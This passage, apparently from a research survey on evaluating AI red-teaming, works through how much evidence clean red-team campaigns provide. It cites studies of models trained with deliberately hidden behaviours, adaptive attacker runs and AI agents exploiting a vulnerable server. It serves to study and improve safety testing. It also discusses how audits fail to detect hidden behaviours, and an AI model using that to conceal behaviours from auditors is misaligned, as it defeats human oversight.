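Zhou and colleagues' audit takes the choice of individual prompts away from the red team. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes a way to use campaigns in which the red team keeps that choice. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, and its outcome is whether the campaign found a failure. Running another independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and sharing no information between the trials.

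Let s₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure if the model's risk is elevated, and s₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After n campaigns without a failure, the odds that the risk is elevated change by a factor of

[(1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The rates in these examples are illustrative and do not come from real red teams:

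| Test | Trials | s₁ | s₀ | Bits from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| Campaign that distinguishes well | 1 campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 |
| Campaign that distinguishes well | 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.85 |
| Campaign that distinguishes poorly | 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 |

A single clean campaign that provides 3.17 bits of evidence reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. But if a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, a clean result provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

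Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security-testing vendor that benefits commercially if skilled testing looks more valuable than public benchmarks. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the comparison depends entirely on the assumed rates.

Estimating s₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the problem. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with deliberately hidden behaviours and measures how often an AI investigator identifies them. The average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, depending on how the developers had trained them. If s₀ were 0.05, a clean campaign would provide 0.96 bits of evidence against the problem using the easiest group as a control, and 0.29 bits using the hardest.

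The controls need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which only 7 of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their documented behaviour. To count, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an unaltered model did. A red team that did not find the documented behaviour in one of the other six might have been right.

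The evidence from several campaigns can also be multiplied only if the campaigns are independent given the model's risk level. Suppose an attacker always finds the problem in 90% of high-risk models and never finds it in the other 10%, because of a blind spot. Then s₁ is 0.90, but the probability of five clean campaigns against a high-risk model is 0.1, not 0.00001. If the attacker also raised a false alarm in 10% of independent campaigns against acceptable models, five clean campaigns would provide 2.6 bits of evidence, not 15.85. A new random seed doesn't remove a blind spot, so a different operator or attack method is a better replication.

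Without a positive control, campaigns still give information about the attacker. If five independent campaigns find no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the next one has less than a 45% chance of finding one. This bound gives no information about p, since even a successful campaign would show only that a failure exists.

### How much campaigns differ

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to count prompts as trials. In three runs, an attacker model learned from its successes while the target learned to resist. Each run included 36,864 attacks, and the overall success rates were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%.

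The average success rate across all 110,592 attacks is 25.3%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points if the attacks are treated as independent. Treating each of the three runs as one observation instead gives a 95% interval from about 5% to 45%. The success rates of the runs vary as much as those of independent samples of about 29 attacks each. This figure is very rough because there are only three runs, and some of the variation comes from the different sets of harmful requests they used. But a correlation of 0.035 between attacks in the same run would be enough to produce this much variation.

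*Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns of the same mistake in tests of AI agents. Running four models on three tasks gives 12 results, but they aren't 12 independent trials, because results on the same task resemble one another.

Other repeated experiments are too small to separate differences between campaigns from chance. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points in attack success rate across three repeats of six experiments. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit repeated attacks with five random seeds in *The Great Pretender* (2026) and found differences of up to 20 points in most settings and 50 in one. Their test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.

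The largest set of repeated campaigns comes from attacks on ordinary software. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four AI attackers 100 times against a server with three services. The services were deliberately vulnerable, so the server was also a positive control. An outage cut short 39 of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4, so that model is not in the table. The other three are small, older models.

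| Services exploited | qwen2.5-coder:14b | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| One | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 36 | 7 | 38 |
| All three | 25 | 85 | 56 |

A team that ran the qwen attacker once on a server with three known weaknesses would have had a 21% chance of finding nothing. That attacker exploited the database weakness in 44% of runs, so a team would need six runs for at least a 95% chance of finding it.

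Even these runs shared some information. A scanning tool saved its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs reused them. Erdem estimates that this shortened each run by 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps. In another study, leftover data of this kind could reveal to a new campaign where an earlier one had succeeded.

Repeating a campaign can also uncover different failures. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), AI models searched the same code for security flaws twice. Depending on the model, the two runs shared 35% to 83% of their combined confirmed flaws. A red team that repeats its campaign can add every new failing prompt to the lower bound on p, even if the campaigns shared information.
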